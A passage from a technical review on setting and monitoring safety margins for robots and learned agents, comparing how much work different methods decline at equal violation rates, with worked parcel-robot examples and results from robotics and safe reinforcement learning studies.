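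They tested this on records from US intensive-care units, using a model trained at one hospital and applied to three others with different patients. In the first experiment, they simulated outcomes so that older patients had higher risk but were less likely to have a recorded outcome. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the change in patients, or only for the missing outcomes, gave misleading estimates.

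The second experiment used real laboratory results, including markers of heart damage and low blood oxygen. Doctors had ordered these tests for only some patients, so the doctors' decisions, not the model's, determined which outcomes the researchers could see. For a marker of heart strain, the model's error at the original hospital was well below the new method's estimate for two of the other hospitals. Nobody can tell which figure was closer to the true error there, because the untested patients have no results.

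The correction assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those with a test result are typical of the rest. When Ulichney and Coston made selection depend on a hidden factor that also affected outcomes, every estimator became biased, as it did under concept shift. The correction also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being observed. If a robot always refuses a kerb, the outcome of attempting it is never observed, and weighting the other cases cannot make up for the missing data.

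Apart from these laboratory results, the evidence on missing outcomes comes from datasets in which researchers hid known outcomes or simulated them. None of these studies follows a deployed system whose decline went unnoticed because outcomes were missing.

### What an alarm should do to the margin

When some outcomes are available, one measured shock shows whether each possible margin would have held. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this to test many thresholds at once. Each threshold has an evidence score like the one that Trakas and colleagues use to certify margins, except that violations raise it. After each outcome, the method multiplies the score by:

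1 + λ(loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The method rejects a threshold when its score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of ever rejecting a threshold that meets the risk target.

With α and δ at 5% and λ at 3, a violation multiplies a margin's score by 3.85 and a safe delivery multiplies it by 0.85. The engineers reject the margin when its score reaches 20. If the suspension is worn, rejection takes about 13 measured deliveries for the 1.64 g margin and about 39 for a 2 g margin.

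The robot should switch at once to a wide margin that the engineers chose in advance, or to its fallback, and narrow the margin only after new trials support it. Switching to the smallest margin not yet rejected would be a mistake. After 13 measurements, that could be 2 g, which still fails on 16% of deliveries. Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee applies to each threshold separately, not to a rule that repeatedly chooses among those not yet rejected.

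A label-free alarm gives even less guidance, because it contains no measured shocks. It can justify a wider margin and an early retest, but it can't show how many g to add. The absence of an alarm should never narrow the margin or postpone a certificate's expiry date, since no alarm sounds in either of the two worlds described earlier.

The operator can also tolerate fairly frequent false alarms. Widening the robot's margin from 1.64 to 2.64 g for 100 deliveries adds about 60 units of loss, and a retest might add 80. The total, 140 units, is about what the robot loses over 80 deliveries when a 1 g rise in shock goes undetected. A 20% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm may therefore be too strict for a robot that works for years. Schirmer and colleagues suggest limiting the average frequency of false alarms instead when late detection is the greater danger.

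### Harm before the alarm

The guarantees above, like the one for the UNISafe filter, limit only false alarms, not the number of violations that occur before a justified alarm.

Averaging over all cases since release can make the delay much longer, especially after a long safe history. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 deliveries with a violation rate of 5% when its suspension wears out and the rate rises to 26%. Even if the operator knew every outcome, the average since release would pass 10% only after about 310 more deliveries, with about 80 violations. If the suspension wore out after 10,000 deliveries instead, it would take about 3,100 more, with about 810 violations. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every delivery and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This limits how often false alarms occur on average, but it no longer limits the chance of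 ever having one.

Labels can also accumulate slowly. In the image test by Zhang and colleagues, the alarm came about 160 steps after the risk exceeded its limit. Each step contained 16 cases, so the delay was about 2,560 cases.

Monitoring is most useful for changes that show up in the inputs, such as a move to the cobbled old town, but even then a modest margin is risky. With a margin of 1.64 g, 21% of deliveries there are violations. If the alarm took 430 deliveries to go off, as in the census test, there would be about 89 violations, but a 5% target allows only 22. To meet the target during those deliveries, the robot would need a margin of 3.29 g from the start, which the monitor was meant to make unnecessary.

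## What does caution cost at equal risk?

A margin as wide as the 3.29 g needed in the old town also loses work, and another method might be as safe and lose less. An agent that always declines never causes a violation, so a fair comparison adjusts each method until all have the same measured rate of violations, then counts the work each gives up.

### A curve of violations against refusals

Each margin can be measured by the share of tasks that end in a violation and the share the agent declines. Plotting these shares against each other for every margin, from none to very wide, gives a curve. If the agent slows down instead of declining tasks, lost reward is plotted in place of the share declined. At any given violation rate, the better method declines fewer tasks.

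Suppose the parcel robot can't slow down and has to accept or decline each delivery. The true shocks are normally distributed with a mean of 7 g and a standard deviation of 2.24 g, so 9% of deliveries would exceed the 10 g limit if the robot accepted them all. Compare a robot whose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 g with one whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 g. (In both cases, the errors are normal and unrelated to the prediction.)

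With the same 1 g margin, the less accurate robot seems more useful, since it declines 2% of deliveries and the accurate one declines 16%. But it also causes violations on 8.1% of deliveries, compared with 1.2%. At equal risk, the accurate robot does far more work:

| Violations per 100 deliveries offered | Declined, errors of 1 g | Declined, errors of 2 g |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 25 |
| 2 | 12 | 46 |
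| 1 | 17 | 62 |

The table also shows that reducing violations from two to one requires the accurate robot to decline about 5 more deliveries and the other robot about 16 more. By the v/C rule applied to refusals, the reduction is worthwhile only if a violation is more than about 5 times as bad as a declined delivery for the accurate robot, or about 16 times as bad for the other.

The violation rate depends on whether it is measured over all deliveries offered or only those accepted. At one violation per 100 deliveries offered, the less accurate robot accepts only 38 of every 100, so 2.6% of the parcels it carries receive too large a shock.

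### Damaged robots that can take another route

In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) made this kind of comparison using simulated four-legged and humanoid robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Each mission offered a direct route with three hazardous stretches, a mixed route with one, and a long detour with none. The robot could also decline and ask for help. Before choosing, it made two test runs on fairly easy terrain to show how the damage affected it.

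The study compared four kinds of output that a learned model can give the planner:

- A decision policy scores the three routes and the option of declining, having learned which choice was best for other robots.
- A penalised policy does the same, but its training subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any route the robot could not complete.
- A route-outcome model predicts whether the robot can complete each route, and how long it would take.
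- A "capability contract" predicts success and travel time on each type of terrain, then combines these predictions along a route.

For each type of robot, Iqbal and Kumar used 200 damaged robots to fit the models, 100 to calibrate the margins and 100 to test the result. They set the margins by conformal risk control, defining a robot's loss as the share of its missions on which the planner chose an infeasible route. A wider margin can make a planner switch to a worse route, so they used the upper envelope described earlier. With 100 calibration robots, a 5% limit allows an average calibration loss of 4.05%, and a 2% limit allows only 1.02%.

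This table gives the percentage of missions declined, averaged over 20 ways of dividing the fitting and calibration robots:

| Limit on infeasible selections | Four-legged: policy | Four-legged: route model | Four-legged: contract | Humanoid: policy | Humanoid: route model | Humanoid: contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 32.4 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
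| 5% | 31.8 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 56.6 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| 2% | 60.7 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 81.8 | 71.5 | 59.9 |

Without a limit, the three methods declined similar numbers of missions, so a test of ordinary performance would not have shown most of the difference between them. At the 5% limit, the policy's measured rate of infeasible selections was no lower than the other methods' (3.5% against 2.8% on the four-legged robot), so its extra refusals did not make it safer.

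The difference arises because the planner can switch to a safer route when the limit tightens. In an example from the paper, the policy gives the mixed route a score of 0.62, the detour 0.25 and declining 0.10. These scores measure confidence that a choice is best, so they don't show whether the robot could complete the detour. When the required lead over declining rises above 0.52, the robot declines. The route model gives the mixed route a feasibility score of 0.84 and the detour 0.97. If the planner requires 0.9, it rejects the mixed route and takes the detour.

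A well-chosen penalty recovered much of the loss, but the best penalty depended on the limit. On the four-legged robot, training with a penalty of 1 reduced refusals to 8.2% at the 5% limit. At the 2% limit, the resulting policy declined 43.5% of missions, while one trained with a penalty of 10 declined 16.1%. The second policy was too cautious under looser limits and still declined 14.6% of missions at the 10% limit. The outcome models needed only a new margin for each limit. Iqbal and Kumar did not test a policy that receives the limit as an input. Such a policy might also learn to switch routes.

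Even when the outcomes were known, caution sometimes meant giving up many missions. When the limit fell from 5% to 2%, the four-legged robot with the contract gave up about 1.8 missions for each infeasible selection it avoided, compared with about 10 under the policy. The humanoid gave up about 7.6 with either method, likely in part because it more often had no feasible route to switch to when damaged.

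The 5% limit applies to the choice of route, not to falls. Iqbal and Kumar called a route feasible if the robot succeeded in both recorded trials on every stretch. On a stretch that it crosses successfully 70% of the time, the robot would succeed in both trials almost half the time, so a "feasible" route can still end in a fall. They also combined results from separate stretches and never ran a whole route. The limit holds on average over robots and calibration sets, and the humanoid's measured rate reached 5.8% in one split of the data.

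The guarantee does not cover damage outside the range used for calibration. On 80 four-legged robots with more severe damage, the planners still selected infeasible routes on fewer than 5% of missions, but they declined 45% to 61%. Every method included a separate check that makes a robot decline if its test runs look unfamiliar. The result is encouraging for this kind of damage, but it doesn't show that the check would detect other kinds.

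A cautious robot gives up some work only because its condition is unknown. Iqbal and Kumar measured how well each source of information ranked successful crossings of hazardous terrain above failed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the four-legged robot, a model from before the damage scored 0.60, and the average over other damaged robots scored 0.67. The two test runs raised the score to 0.87. Four trials on every hazard also gave 0.87, but with 17.5 falls per robot instead of 0.05. A short check on easy ground may therefore let the robot do more work than a better-chosen margin would, if the damage affects how it moves there.

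### Fixed and varying margins in a formation

A margin that varies with the situation can also save work. In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, Suganda and Hu (2026) simulated a robot that follows a leader robot and has to keep it within a distance range and inside the follower's camera view. The follower's estimate of the leader's position is least accurate near the edge of the view, where an error is also most likely to matter.

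Three margins were calibrated on 450 runs. The loose one came from errors well inside the safe region and allowed a 45% error rate. The strict one came from errors near the limits and allowed 1%. Both stayed fixed throughout a run. The third varied with distance from the limits, allowing error rates of 1% near them, 10% further in and 45% well inside, with a smooth transition between zones.

In 100 trials of each method, the follower succeeded 4% of the time with no margin, 23% with the loose margin, 73% with the strict one and 95% with the varying one. The loose margin failed because it was too small near the limits. The strict margin often failed because it left the controller with no permitted command, even when the situation was not dangerous.

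This comparison does not hold risk equal, because the success rate counts as failures both violations and runs in which the controller had no permitted command. The 27 failures under the strict margin could therefore include many violations or few. Suganda and Hu also tested only two fixed margins, and a margin between those two might have had a success rate above 73%. Subtracting the three error rates from 100% leaves a guaranteed success rate of only 44%, much lower than the measured rate.

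### Reward and cost on shared benchmarks

Offline safe reinforcement learning, in which agents learn only from recorded runs, offers broader comparisons. Researchers commonly use DSRL, a set of 38 simulated tasks. They scale each agent's reward so that 0 and 1 roughly match the worst and best recorded runs, and they divide its measured harm by the harm budget. An agent counts as safe if this ratio is at most 1, and the safe agent with the highest reward ranks first.

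Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ten methods under three budgets per task. These are six of their averages for the nine driving tasks:

| Method | How it learns | Budget used | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | Makes pessimistic estimates of reward and cost | 6% | −0.06 |
| FISOR | Stays where it expects no violation at all | 8% | 0.36 |
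| TraC | Imitates good runs and avoids bad ones | 54% | 0.53 |
| BC-Safe | Imitates only runs within the budget | 58% | 0.18 |
| RCDT | Imitates runs that match a reward and cost target, with a penalty for cost | 71% | 0.69 |
| CDT | As RCDT, without the penalty and other additions | 95% | 0.40 |

Two pairs of methods can be compared at roughly equal risk. CPQ and FISOR both caused less than a tenth of the allowed harm, but only FISOR earned a positive reward. TraC and BC-Safe caused similar amounts of harm, and TraC earned almost three times as much reward. RCDT, the paper's own method, earned more than TraC but also caused more harm, so the table doesn't show which is better at equal harm.

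Averaging over budgets or tasks can also hide violations. An agent that incurs a cost of 15 under each of three budgets, 10, 20 and 40, uses 150%, 75% and 38% of them. Its average is 88%, so it counts as safe even though it exceeds the smallest budget by 50%. RCDT used 95% of the budget on average across 17 movement and navigation tasks, but exceeded it on four of them, once by 146%.

Caution reduces reward much more on some tasks than on others. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of adding a penalty for predicted cost to an otherwise unchanged agent. On a dense-traffic driving task, cost fell from 94% to 14% of the budget while reward stayed about the same, at 0.40 and 0.43. On a hopping task with a speed limit, cost fell from 65% to 22%, but reward dropped from 0.54 to 0.15. Hopping faster earns more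 reward, so the speed limit conflicts directly with the goal. Some caution can even improve performance by preventing wasted attempts, as Prinster and colleagues found.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, tested agents on a problem built from about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent steered one ship while the others replayed their recorded paths, and each moment within 555 m of another ship counted as a close encounter. Their method, BCRL, permits only actions after which the agent could still stay within its remaining harm budget. The results look much like a risk-against-refusal curve:

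| Who steered | Time in close encounters | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

CCAC spent the least time in close encounters, but its ship never reached its destination. It also travelled almost five times as fast as the captains and strayed far from their routes, so its low figure doesn't reflect careful sailing. BCRL and CAPS are harder to rank, because CAPS spent slightly less time in close encounters but completed fewer voyages. A fair comparison would require making BCRL more cautious until its ship spent 23% of the time in close encounters, as CAPS's did.

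### True costs that a deployed agent would lack

Although these agents learn from fixed records, their tests supply true costs that a deployed agent could not rely on having. Some agents use these costs while acting. RCDT subtracts each observed cost from its target for the rest of the run. BCRL subtracts the harm so far from its budget and spreads the remainder over the steps still to come.

Suppose the parcel robot used BCRL's rule with a budget of 10 units of damage over 100 manoeuvres, which allows 0.1 units per manoeuvre at the start (ignoring discounting). After 50 manoeuvres, it has caused 8 units of damage. With harm reports, the rule would allow 0.04 units for each remaining manoeuvre. Without them, it would still treat all 10 units as unused and allow 0.2, five times too much. The published results don't measure this failure, because the simulator reports all harm.

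Researchers also use true costs to choose which version of an agent to report. Hu and colleagues select configurations by their measured cost and reward. Brahmanage and Kumar report each agent's final version in their main results, and note that picking the best version during training requires a simulator.

Changing one setting in BCRL can raise cost on one task and lower it on another. The setting controls how strongly BCRL's cost critic favours the lowest-cost outcomes in the data. On a task with a rolling ball, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased cost from 7% to 309% of the budget and reduced reward from 0.20 to 0.06. On a task with a drone, the same change cut cost from 54% to 11% and reward from 0.58 to 0.16. An operator who cannot measure cost could not tell which of these had happened.

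Brahmanage and Kumar also tested weaker cost critics by stopping training after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps, and they describe the resulting rise in violations as minor. This suggests that BCRL doesn't need a fully trained critic. However, even the weakest critic had learned from correct costs in the environment where it was tested, so the result doesn't cover changes after release, such as worn suspension.

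### Harm caused by the margin itself

Strict margins have caused problems in simulation beyond lost work. Suganda and Hu's strict margin left the follower with no permitted command, and stopping might not have helped, because the leader could then have driven out of view. In the crowd simulation by Gonzales and colleagues, the fixed margin led to more collisions than the adaptive one, but far fewer than no margin. UNISafe's more cautious version left many tasks unfinished, which is harmless when the task is stacking blocks but might not be when a patient is waiting for medicine.

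Most of these tests treat a refusal as harmless; in Iqbal and Kumar's study, for example, a declined mission counts as zero loss. None of the simulations included a customer who depended on the declined task or a worker who could switch the margin off, so they cannot show how often caution blocks a needed service or leads people to override it. An operator can find out by recording what happens after each refusal: who did the task instead, how late it was done, whether anything broke, and whether someone overrode the robot.

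Those records could change which margin is best. Suppose couriers carry the deliveries that the less accurate robot declines. Tightening the robot's margin from two violations per 100 deliveries to one gives the couriers about 16 more parcels. If they damage more than about 6% of those, tightening the margin increases the total number of damaged parcels.
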